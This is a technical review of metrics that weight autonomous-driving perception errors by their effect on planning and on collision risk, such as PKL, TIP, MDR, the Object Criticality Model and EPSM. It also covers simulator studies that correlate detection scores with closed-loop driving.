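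TIP does not fully solve the problem of early and late braking, however. Suppose the cone really is in the vehicle's path and the detector places it 2 to 3 m to the left. Braking should score 95 higher than driving on, but the planner scores it 5 lower, so TIP is again −100. The phantom obstacle made the vehicle brake unnecessarily, which was 5 worse than driving on, whereas the misplaced detection makes it hit the cone, which is 95 worse than braking. TIP scores both errors the same because it compares the planner's preferences in the true and detected scenes, not the actual consequences of what the vehicle does.

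Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes with real perception errors. When the metrics ranked a pair differently, the drivers sided with TIP over NDS 82% of the time, but over PKL only 61% of the time. When Li and Yang compared three detectors, all three metrics ranked them in the same order.

Two later proposals account for the direction of the harm. The braking loss that Cong and Luong use can penalize late braking more than early braking. They compared this loss with four ordinary measures of perception error on nuScenes. On 25% to 51% of the frames where both the loss and the perception measure changed, one improved while the other got worse. Tanaka and colleagues build the direction into the matching rule. Their Planning-aware Average Precision ignores hidden objects and rejects a match if the box's nearest surface is too far beyond the object's true nearest surface. It doesn't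 run a planner, and it assumes that a box placed too near usually just makes the vehicle stop safely.

### Whose planner?

All these scores depend on a planner or on assumptions about one. If a planner ignores cyclists, a detector can miss every cyclist without changing the plan, and PKL will be zero, its best possible value. A low score may therefore mean either that an error is harmless or that the planner fails to respond to a real hazard.

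The errors that matter can also differ between good planners. Li and Yang tested a car travelling at 14 m/s that failed to detect a stationary vehicle in its path. One version of the car was tuned for comfort and needed about 30 m to stop, while the other braked harder and needed about 20 m. For the comfort-tuned version, the TIP score was worst when the missed vehicle was 30 m away. At 20 or 25 m, the car would have hit the vehicle even with perfect detection, so the miss changed less. PKL and the distance-weighted SDE metric both gave worse scores to nearer misses.

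The choice of planner can strongly affect the results. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passed the same detections to two planners and let each drive for 16 seconds at a time, with other road users following their recorded paths. When given the true objects instead of detections, one planner succeeded in 89.7% of cases and the other in only 56.8%, so the second often failed for reasons unrelated to perception. A method that improved the detections helped the stronger planner with all three detectors tested, but the weaker one with only two.

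A plan can also change for reasons unrelated to the road. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and measured how the plan of PlanT 2.0, a leading planner for CARLA, changed. They found that listing the same objects in a different order could also change the plan, so they count an object as relevant only if removing it changes the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m on average. 99% of the reordering effects stay within these limits. PKL has no such threshold, so some of its score may come from similarly irrelevant changes in the plan.

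Guo and colleagues point out another weakness in PKL's planner. It does not take the vehicle's route as an input, so it cannot determine whether to turn left or right at a junction. They propose adding the route and the past movements of other road users.

Li and Yang do not think dependence on a planner is necessarily a drawback, but they recommend testing the planner thoroughly first and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. Their own planner had driven 100,000 miles on city streets, with a human intervention about every 111 miles, whereas PKL's had been validated on less than 200 miles of recorded driving. This approach works well for a company choosing a detector for its own cars, since it wants to know which errors its planner cannot handle. It is less helpful for a public leaderboard, where one planner would determine everyone's ranking.

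### Weights from a cost function

In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) set out four requirements for a task-aware metric. It should be easy to compute, be easy to interpret, capture asymmetry by giving different scores to equally large errors with different consequences, and not depend on any one planner. They argue that PKL fails the last requirement because either the detector or the planner could cause a poor score.

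Instead of a planner, this approach uses a cost function that describes good driving and that many different planners could minimize. It adds up penalties for leaving the lane, facing the wrong way, being far from the goal, steering or accelerating sharply, and being close to other road users now or in the near future. The weights of these penalties were learned from human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes. Paths that minimized the cost stayed close to the human ones, with a maximum error of about 0.6 to 0.7 m in each direction in an average scene.

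The gradient of this cost with respect to an object's position measures how much the cost would change if the object moved slightly. If *gₐ* is the size of that gradient for road user *a*, and *f* a function that turns it into a weight, the planning-informed version of an existing error measure is

$$\text{PI-error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} f(g_a)\cdot \text{error}_a$$

In a simulated head-on encounter, Ivanovic and Pavone compared two equally inaccurate predictions of the other vehicle's path. The gradient was 0.90 for the prediction that veered into the ego vehicle's path, 0.21 for the one that veered away, and 0.57 for the true path. They increased the weight only for predictions with a gradient above the true path's, so the first got a weight of 1 + (0.90 − 0.57) = 1.33 and the second a weight of 1.

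For detection, they divide the permitted distance between box centres by 1 + *gₐ*, so a detector must place influential objects more accurately for those detections to count as correct. This lowered the AP of MEGVII on nuScenes, so some of its position errors involved objects that mattered to the plan. But a stricter tolerance cannot raise AP, and because the test used only one detector, it could not show whether the metric changes rankings. In a separate test, the path-prediction model Trajectron++ made its most accurate single forecasts for the vehicles that influenced the plan most. This supports the objection that good models tend to do well on the objects that matter most to the plan.

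Gradients have a weakness of their own, because they describe only small changes. Li and Yang illustrate this with a cost of 1/*d* for being at distance *d* from an object:

| True distance | Detected distance | Gradient × error | Actual change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The gradient method rates the second error as worse, although the first changes the cost more. A missed object is an even harder case because it is not a small shift in position.

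McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, tested gradient weights by driving with them in CARLA. They trained models to predict pedestrians' paths and counted collisions in 100 runs along a street where people sometimes crossed. Their alternative to gradients replaces one pedestrian's true path with a predicted one, checks how much the vehicle's controls change, and uses the largest change over ten such predictions as the weight. They also trained a model solely to produce the right controls:

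| Training objective | Collisions | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate paths, no weights | 11 | 2.09 m |
| Accurate paths, gradient weights | 4 | 1.98 m |
| Accurate paths, weights from swapped predictions | 1 | 2.14 m |
| Right controls only | 14 | 3.48 m |

The model with the fewest collisions was slightly less accurate on average than the unweighted one, so ranking the two by average error gives the wrong order. The gap between 11 collisions and 1 is probably real, but the gap between 4 and 1 could easily be chance. Calculating gradients from the true paths instead of the predicted ones reduced collisions only to 9. The model trained only on the planner's output (last row) hit the most people, which is a reason not to rely on that output alone. The test covers path prediction in one simple scenario, not detection.

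### Planner-centric metrics since 2025

Newer work often uses a planner to decide which objects matter and then scores detection in the usual way. *SToRe3D* (2026) gave a fixed planner different numbers of detected road users and found that the planner's performance stopped improving at 10 to 20. It therefore calculates mAP and NDS only for road users that may interact with the ego vehicle's future path. This scoring doesn't require running a planner, but the result from one planner does not prove that the other road users can be safely ignored. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) trains a model to estimate how much each object affects a planner's decisions. The model is fast enough to use while driving.

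*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the planner-centric idea while the vehicle is driving. The system first runs a detector on a low-resolution image. It then inserts hypothetical objects into the scene to find the places where an unseen object would change the planner's action, and examines those places at higher resolution. It also rechecks the detections that the current action depends on. On three datasets, the braking decision in about 98% of frames was the same as when the whole image was processed at the higher resolution, with roughly a quarter of the pixels. In CARLA, the system reduced unnecessary hard stops from 4.0 to 3.1 per run.

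Pham Cong and colleagues used the same system to test directly whether the results depend on the planner. They switched to a controller that brakes for objects along a curved path, but kept checking the places that mattered to the original straight-path controller. The F1 score for braking, which combines precision and recall, was 4 to 12 points lower than when they checked the places that mattered to the new controller.

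## Metrics that estimate the danger of each error

A planner-centric score depends on the planner used to compute it. Another group of metrics uses distances and speeds, without a planner, to estimate an error's criticality, which is how much danger or avoidance effort it creates for the ego vehicle. The most common starting point is time-to-collision (TTC), the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car driving at 15 m/s toward a stationary object 30 m ahead has a TTC of two seconds.

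Time to collision (TTC) dates from 1972 and is one of many measures of how critical a traffic situation is, reviewed in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021). The danger indicated by a given TTC depends on the type of perception error. If the detector misses a real object at a TTC of two seconds, the car has two seconds before a crash. If the object is a phantom with the same TTC, there is nothing to hit, and the danger is that the car brakes hard for no reason with another vehicle close behind. TTC also assumes constant speeds, so it is infinite for two cars travelling one behind the other at 36 km/h, 10 m apart, until the front car brakes.

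### Effort to brake and to steer

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore score missed objects and phantoms separately. Both scores start from the constant braking that would keep the ego vehicle from reaching the object. For a stationary object at distance *R*, a speed *v* and a reaction time *t*, it is

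$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t)}$$

Kaul and colleagues assume a delay of 0.3 seconds between sensor and brakes, in which a car at 15 m/s covers 4.5 m. If the detector first sees the object at 40 m, the car must brake at 225/(2 × 35.5), or about 3.2 m/s². At 20 m, it must brake at 225/(2 × 15.5), or about 7.3 m/s². They cap the result at the physical limit of around 10 m/s². For a moving object, the calculation uses the closing speed instead of the car's speed, and for a missed one it also includes the object's own acceleration.

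The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking required while the detector misses an object. Values below 2 m/s² count as safe, 2 to 4 as moderate, 4 to 6 as critical and anything higher as imminent danger. Detecting the stationary object at 40 m instead of 20 m thus lowers the error's rating from imminent danger to moderate.

The danger of a phantom also depends on how long it lasts, so False Speed Reduction (FSR) multiplies the average braking demand by the phantom's duration in seconds. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the FSR was 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), well above the 2.5 m/s threshold for a critical error.

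FSR can be much higher than the speed a real car would lose. The recorded car doesn't slow down for the phantom, so the braking demand keeps adding up. The average also leaves out frames without any braking demand, while the duration includes them. A phantom that requires braking at 10 m/s² in only one frame of a 20-second scene therefore gets an FSR of 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is also the highest value in the nuScenes results.

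Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the smallest sideways acceleration a car would need to steer clear of an object. If the car must move sideways by Δ*y* and has *T* seconds left after its reaction time, LEA = 2Δ*y*/*T*². Two cars 1.8 m wide, with a margin of half a metre, need 2.3 m between their centres. With one second left, LEA is therefore 4.6 m/s² for a car straight ahead and 1.6 m/s² for one already 1.5 m to the side. In one scene, the detector missed a car in the ego vehicle's lane for 38 frames. MDR reached its cap of 10 m/s², but LEA was only 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free, which LEA does not take into account.

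### Most errors demand little, and many of the rest are off the road ahead

The braking formula doesn't account for whether an object is in the way, so Kaul and colleagues first check whether a collision is possible. They draw an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position and let it grow over time to cover braking, accelerating and swerving. They score an error only if the ellipses of the ego vehicle and the object overlap within five seconds. With a sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the ellipse of a 1.8 m wide car reaches 0.9 + *τ*² metres to each side after *τ* seconds. That is 25.9 m after five seconds, so two cars driving side by side 50 m apart count as a possible collision. On nuScenes, the check kept 98% of the missed objects and 93% of the phantoms.

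Across three detection pipelines and two datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds. This supports the claim that many perception errors hardly matter for driving. The true share is probably higher, because about 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, with median offsets of more than 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter check, which moves each vehicle's box along a single predicted path. This reduced the number of critical misses of cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47. The stricter check can overlook collisions that would follow from a change of course, so neither count is correct. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find recordings to examine more closely, and write that the metrics "are not substitutes for closed-loop safety validation".

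For cars on nuScenes, the totals over all errors were:

| Pipeline | Missed cars | Total MDR (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT but a third less false braking, because AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer. A plain count of phantoms would have ranked the two in the wrong order for false braking. This was the only one of the eight comparisons (missed objects and phantoms, for cars and trucks, on both datasets) in which total effort and the number of errors ranked the three pipelines differently. The agreement in the other seven fits the objection that harmful errors make up a similar share of every detector's errors. The test used a confidence cut-off of 0.1 for all three pipelines,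 and tuning the cut-off for each pipeline could change the order.

### The Object Criticality Model

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight the objects instead of the errors. Their Object Criticality Model gives each object three scores between 0 and 1: for its current distance, for the closest distance at which it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and for the time until then. Each score has the same form, and the weight *κ* combines them:

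$$\kappa_x = \max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{x^2}{Z^2}\Big), \qquad \kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

where *x* is the distance or time in question and *Z* a limit that the user chooses for it. With limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, which the paper uses in one of its examples, an ego vehicle at 72 km/h would weight three cars as follows:

| Object | Distance now | Closest distance | Time until then | Weight |
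|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead in the same lane | 40 m | 0 m | 2 s | 1.00 |
| Car ahead in the same lane, same speed | 25 m | – | – | 0.31 |
| Parked car, 20 m ahead and 45 m to the side | 49 m | 45 m | 1 s | 0.98 |

The stationary car gets full weight, which it did not get when weighted by distance alone. The other two results are less sensible. The parked car gets a high weight even though it will never be closer than 45 m, because the ego vehicle will draw level with it in a second and one high score is enough for a high weight. The model sets the last two scores to zero for a car that keeps exactly the ego vehicle's speed. If that car drove slightly slower, its closest distance would be 0 m and its weight would jump to 1.

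The weights then replace the counts in precision and recall. Let *κ* be an object's weight calculated from its true position and speed, and *κ*′ the weight calculated from the detector's estimates. The safety-weighted recall is

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa'}{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa + \sum_{\text{missed}} \kappa}$$

with a maximum of 1. The reliability-weighted precision works in a similar way and penalizes phantoms by their weight. Because the numerator of the recall uses the detector's own estimates, exaggeration can hide a miss. If a detector finds one object of weight 0.5 but places it so close that its estimated weight is 1, and misses another of weight 0.5, its recall is 1/(0.5 + 0.5), a perfect score.

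Ceccarelli and Montecchi used these two measures to calculate a critical average precision for nine detectors on nuScenes. They counted only cars and tried 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The resulting ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the object, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 m. Seven of the nine detectors are variants of the same lidar-based design, so many of these changes are swaps between similar detectors. The study did not test whether the detectors that moved up lead to safer driving.

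### Does a planner do better with fewer objects?

A car could use the same weights while driving to remove irrelevant detections before they reach the planner. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested this with six detectors on ten nuScenes scenes. They kept a detection only if both its confidence and its estimated criticality exceeded a threshold, and measured the effect with PKL, the planner-centric metric for which lower is better.

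Three lidar-based detectors improved substantially, with mean PKL for one of them, REG, falling from 79 to 44. The two camera-based detectors barely improved (FCOS3D went from 4.10 to 4.08), and the mean for the sixth detector, SSN, got slightly worse when all object types were counted. The worst single scene also got worse in some cases, probably because the filter had removed a detection the planner needed. A second rule, which required more confidence for irrelevant objects and less for critical ones, usually worked even better.

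The large gains are hard to dismiss, but they occurred with detectors that led to very poor plans before filtering. SSN, for example, had a mean unfiltered PKL of 3.5, even though its mAP of 46% was almost the same as REG's 45%. The small gains mean little, because the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the lowest PKL on the same ten scenes they used to measure the gains. The best thresholds also varied widely between detectors, so a developer would have to search for them again every time the model changed.

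In an earlier experiment, Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead kept every detection with high criticality, however low its confidence. They report in *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) that this recovered a bus that REG had detected with too little confidence, and moved the plan closer to the one for the true objects. But it also let in many phantoms, and REG's mean PKL rose from 79 to 81. PKL does not measure safety, so the rise does not show whether recovering the bus outweighed adding the phantoms. The next section covers *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, in which Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi compare PKL directly with the Object Criticality Model.

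### What the car would hit, and how hard

None of these weights depends on who would get hurt. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this by estimating the collision that a missed object could cause. Its metric predicts all road users' movements over the ego vehicle's stopping time plus 10%. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than the safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for safe driving. The estimated impact speed and the type of road user then determine a factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. The metric multiplies the scores for detection and tracking quality by the lowest factor in the frame. Slow detection of a critical object lowers the result further.

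In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no phantoms, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have killed, so the safety score was 0. Volk and colleagues also compared three image-based detectors on KITTI and on a simulated motorway:

| Detector | KITTI, mAP | KITTI, safety score | Motorway, mAP | Motorway, safety score |
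|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On the motorway, RRC had the lowest mAP but the highest safety score. Volk and colleagues attribute this to RRC finding the most relevant objects, even though it found the fewest. The high score may instead come from how the score is calculated. Half of the basic detection score is the average overlap between the boxes and the objects the detector found, so a detector that finds only 4% of the objects but draws exact boxes around them can still get most of that half. All three motorway scores fall in the lowest of the five safety classes, "insufficient".

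Some of the same researchers replaced the fixed factors with injury statistics in *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). The weight of an object is its criticality times the severity of a possible collision. Criticality comes mainly from the TTC, through a curve that falls from nearly 1 at one second to nearly 0 at four. It can also come from a near miss, from a vehicle approaching from behind, or from a pedestrian close enough to step into the way. For pedestrians, severity comes from a model that other researchers fitted to real accidents. With the impact speed *V* in km/h and the pedestrian's age *A*, the probability of death or serious injury is

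$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -2.9893 + 0.0013\,V^2 + 0.0286\,A$$

For a 40-year-old pedestrian, this gives a 34% probability of death or serious injury at 30 km/h and 80% at 50 km/h, which EPSM converts into severities of about 0.27 and 0.64. A separate formula for deaths raises the severity above 0.8 when the probability of death exceeds 50%. EPSM comes closer to measuring injuries than CARLA's Driving Score, which ignores impact speed. But the conversion treats a probability below 50% as no harm to the pedestrian, which understates a one-in-three chance of death or serious injury.

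The object score counts the worst error 16 times and the next worst four times, so that many good detections cannot offset a dangerous miss. EPSM then combines this score with one for lane detection and adjusts the result if, for example, a missed object is in the lane that the system has identified as the ego vehicle's own. In a simulated approach to a junction, the sensor model missed a car coming from the left, which then hit the ego vehicle. Over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

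Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accidents, using artificial sensor errors instead of real detectors. The test therefore shows that EPSM responds to a dangerous miss, but it doesn't show that EPSM would rank two real detectors differently from AP. They report that safety scores and ordinary scores agreed in most scenarios.

### How an error changes the risk of the whole system

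All these scores use simple rules to guess what an error leads to. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate it for the closed loop. Their risk function *ρ*(*s*, *ε*) is the cost to expect from situation *s* onward if perception makes the error *ε* now and its later errors follow an assumed pattern. A setting between 0 and 1 shifts the calculation from the average outcome toward the worst ones, for developers who don't trust the assumed pattern. The importance of perceiving a situation correctly is then

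$$w(s) = \max_{\varepsilon}\,\rho(s,\varepsilon) - \rho(s,0)$$

the difference between the riskiest error and no error at all.

One application of this weighting is an aircraft that must spot another aircraft with a camera and climb or descend to avoid it. The weight is highest when there is just enough time to get out of the way. It is low when the two are so close that they will collide whether or not the detector detects the other aircraft. MDR, by contrast, reaches its maximum when it is too late to stop.

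Corso and colleagues used the risk function for training rather than ranking. They generated more training images of situations with high weights and added a penalty for risky errors to the training objective. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would all have been near mid-air collisions without evasive action. Compared with ordinary training, the extra images alone cut the number of near collisions by 33%. The penalty alone helped only slightly, and the two together cut the number by 37%.

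A developer of driving systems could use the same method to find the situations in which a miss matters most and collect more training data there. The 37% figure does not apply to cars, however. Corso and colleagues modeled only one other aircraft, flying straight, and described the situation with five variables. They solved the problem on a grid, which becomes unmanageable with the dozens of road users on a street, and they suggest learned approximations for larger problems. Phantoms also only made their aircraft less efficient, whereas a car that brakes for one can be hit from behind. And a late detection still has some value in a car, because braking reduces the speed of an impact even when it is too late to prevent it.

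The method also assumes that perception depends only on the current situation. This excludes systems that combine information over time, as driving systems routinely do with a tracker.

### Choices that change the verdict

The main objection to all these metrics is that their thresholds, weights and motion models are the designers' choices. Replacing Kaul and colleagues' collision check removed 98% of the critical misses. Smaller changes can also move an error or a detector into a different class:

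| What changes | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time in MDR, for the stationary object first seen at 40 m | 0.3 s: 3.2 m/s², moderate | 1 s: 4.5 m/s², critical |
| Pedestrian's age in EPSM, for an impact at 30 km/h | 40 years: severity 0.27 | 80 years: severity 0.49 |
| EPSM's rule for combining an object score of 0.04 with a lane score of 0.90 | Emphasis on the worse score: 0.16, "insufficient" | Plain average: 0.47, "bad" |
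| Name of the class for a safety score of 0.5 | Volk and colleagues: "good" | Gamerdinger and colleagues: "bad" |

Established criticality metrics disagree just as widely about which objects matter. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (2025) evaluated several of them and found that they work in some kinds of scenario and fail in others. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared six metrics on 5.5 million labelled objects from simulated traffic. TTC had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.08, so it marked few objects as critical and was nearly always right about those. Time-to-accident, the time from the start of an evasive manoeuvre to the collision, had a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.97. By these figures,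 it marked about 150 times as many objects as TTC.

Precision and recall require correct labels, but criticality has no standard definition to base them on. The researchers built their labels partly from existing metrics, including TTC, which helps explain TTC's high precision. They also trained a model that reproduced the labels with an F1 score of 0.94, which shows that the labels are predictable but not that they are correct. The 150-fold disagreement between the two metrics does not depend on the labels.

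The same objection applies to AP, since someone also had to choose an IoU of 0.7 and equal weights for all classes. Developers can measure some of the inputs to criticality metrics, such as their own vehicle's reaction time and braking power. They can also repeat a comparison under many settings, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi did, and trust a ranking more if it hardly changes. But they can't determine from measurements of the vehicle how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid missing one cyclist.

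## Which scores predict driving in simulation

Every metric in the last three sections depends on its designers' judgement of what makes an error dangerous. Researchers can test detectors more directly in a simulator by running the same driving system on the same routes with each detector and checking whether it crashes less with the higher-scoring ones. Few have done this, because testing a single detector can take days of computing. The first team to try it got a result that weakens the case against AP.

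### What a correlation can hide

Studies of this kind sum up the match between scores and driving in a correlation coefficient. If detector *i* has the score *xᵢ* and the driving outcome *yᵢ*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation is 1 or −1 if all the points lie on a straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relation. A score that predicts safe driving correlates negatively with collisions, but researchers usually drop the sign, as do the figures below. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the detectors' ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orders agree.

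Both coefficients can be high even when a score is useless for choosing among the best models. Take six invented detectors:

| Detector | AP | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 12 |
| E | 61 | 15 |
| F | 62 | 18 |

AP correlates with driving performance in simulation, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.99 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.77. Yet it ranks D, E and F in the reverse of the correct order, and F, which has the highest AP, has 50% more collisions than D. AP works well for telling A from F, but a developer choosing among D, E and F would do better to ignore it.

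Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Among similar models, the differences in score are small, while everything else that affects driving varies as much as before. If *r* is the correlation over all models, and the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size, the correlation becomes roughly

$$r_u = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = ¼, the correlation is 0.46. The top hundred entries on KITTI's leaderboard for cars lie within 3.3 points of each other, so this lower figure is the relevant one for choosing between current detectors. A score also correlates less with driving when nearly every model reaches its maximum. For this reason, the collision part of NAVSIM's score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), which compares eight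 driving systems.

### Sixteen detectors on 36 routes

Schreier and colleagues trained lidar detectors of eight designs on data from the CARLA simulator. They trained each for 72 hours and kept one version from halfway through and one from the end, which gave them 16 detectors. They then tested each detector as part of a driving system on the 36 routes of the Longest6 benchmark, which are about 1.5 km long and run through dense traffic in six towns. The tracker, the planner (a neural network called PlanT) and the controller stayed the same throughout. The system got its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so the detector only had to find other road users.

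The researchers averaged each detector's results over the 36 routes and correlated seven scores with two outcomes, the Driving Score and the number of collisions. The table lists all of the scores except NDS weighted by inverse distance. The brackets contain approximate 95% intervals, which a later part explains:

| Score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
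| NDS | 0.852 (0.62–0.95) | 0.907 (0.75–0.97) |
| AP | 0.805 (0.51–0.93) | 0.903 (0.74–0.97) |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 (0.39–0.90) | 0.894 (0.72–0.96) |
| AP weighted by inverse distance | lower than plain AP | 0.955 (0.87–0.98) |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 (0.47–0.92) | 0.770 (0.44–0.92) |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 (0.32–0.89) | 0.653 (0.23–0.87) |

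Plain AP tracked collisions almost as closely as any other score in the test, even though it doesn't account for distance, direction or what the car is about to do. This is the best evidence for the objection that better detectors tend to be better at everything, near and far.

AP can still misrank detectors, even though its correlation with collisions is 0.903. If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that a score ranks two randomly chosen detectors correctly is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. For AP and collisions that is 86%, so AP would misorder about 17 of the 120 pairs that sixteen detectors form. Distance-weighted AP would misorder about 12, and the average displacement of the plan about 26. Most of the misordered pairs would be detectors with similar scores.

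The gain from distance weighting makes sense, because many collisions probably happen when the system misses a road user directly in front of the car. But the weighting lowered the correlation with the Driving Score for both NDS and AP, because it rewards defensive driving.

### What the displacement scores leave open

Displacement scores are planner-centric because they compare the waypoints a planner produces from the detected objects with those it produces from the true objects. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the two sets of waypoints, and the final displacement error is the distance between the last waypoint in each set. Schreier and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on planner-centric scores alone.

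The test favoured these scores in one respect, because the planner used to compute them also drove the car. A public benchmark would have to use a different planner from the one in a given vehicle, so its scores could only match that vehicle's driving less closely. The scores' poor results probably have to do with averaging. The displacement error counts every frame of every route equally, so a half-metre shift on an empty road adds as much as a half-metre shift toward a cyclist. Critics find the same fault in how AP scores boxes.

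Both scores differ from PKL, which compares the planner's probabilities over a grid of positions, and from TIP, which uses a planner's internal costs and does not suit a neural planner like PlanT. No published study appears to have correlated PKL with closed-loop collisions across a set of detectors. Liao and colleagues, in their discussion of PKL, cite the CARLA result as a sign that NDS's measures of box quality have an advantage. This overinterprets the result, because plain AP contains none of those measures and its correlation with collisions was only 0.004 lower than NDS's.

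NDS correlated more strongly with the Driving Score than AP did, at 0.85 to 0.80. Schreier and colleagues used a slightly altered version of NDS, with a single matching distance of 1 m and no attribute errors. When they switched off all of its quality measures and kept only the matching by centre distance, the correlation was 0.82, so some of the lead over AP came from matching boxes by distance instead of overlap.

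### How much sixteen detectors can settle

With so few detectors, luck has a large influence on the coefficients. A standard way to estimate how large is Fisher's transformation, which turns *r* into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Converting the two ends back into correlations gives an approximate 95% interval. For AP and the Driving Score, *z* is 1.11 and the margin for 16 detectors is 0.54, so the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.93. The true correlation could be moderate or very strong.

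Even this is too optimistic, because Fisher's method assumes 16 independent detectors. The 16 are eight designs, each at two stages of training, and the two versions of a design probably make many of the same errors. If each pair counted as one detector, the interval for AP would run from 0.23 to 0.96.

The heavy overlap between the intervals in the table does not by itself mean that the scores are equally good. All the scores come from the same detectors and the same drives, so a detector that drove badly by chance lowers every correlation together. A proper comparison of AP with NDS would also have to account for how closely the two agree. With a difference of 0.05 and eight designs, it would probably not be decisive. The wider gap on collisions, between 0.955 for distance-weighted AP and 0.770 for average displacement, is a better reason to prefer one score over another.

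Other features of the test bear on how far its result carries over to a leaderboard:

- All 16 detectors use lidar. Detectors with different sensors differ most in the kind of errors they make, as PointPillars and MonoDIS do on bicycles, and the test contains no such pair.
- Half of the detectors had only half the training. This widens the spread of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. If the best few covered a quarter of that spread, AP's 0.903 would drop to about 0.47 among them.
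- Schreier and colleagues computed the scores on recordings of each detector's own drives. A benchmark uses one fixed set of recordings, made by somebody else's driving. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the correlations.

They name using only one planner as a limitation, since another planner might react to other features of the detected objects. They also call the Driving Score a relatively simple heuristic.

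### A test in a car park

Liao and colleagues published the second closed-loop test in 2024 at ITSC, a conference on intelligent transport. They also designed USC, the score for how well a predicted box covers the true object as seen from the car. The test used the Prescan simulator and a much simpler task than city driving. A car parks itself by following a fixed path from a hand-off zone to its space, and a pedestrian crosses the driveway. If the detector reports an object within braking range, the car brakes fully. The researchers varied the pedestrian, walking speed, moment of crossing and light, and ran 100 simulations for each of 12 camera-based detectors.

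| Score | Correlation with collision rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21–0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43–0.94 |
| Mean USC | 0.814 | 0.45–0.95 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 0.75–0.98 |

NDS-USC, the average of NDS and mean USC, clearly best predicted driving in simulation. It probably beat both of its parts because box placement and missed detections both affected the runs. In most runs the detector found the pedestrian, so the outcome depended on where it placed the box, which USC measures. In others it missed the pedestrian altogether, and of the two scores, only NDS counts missed objects.

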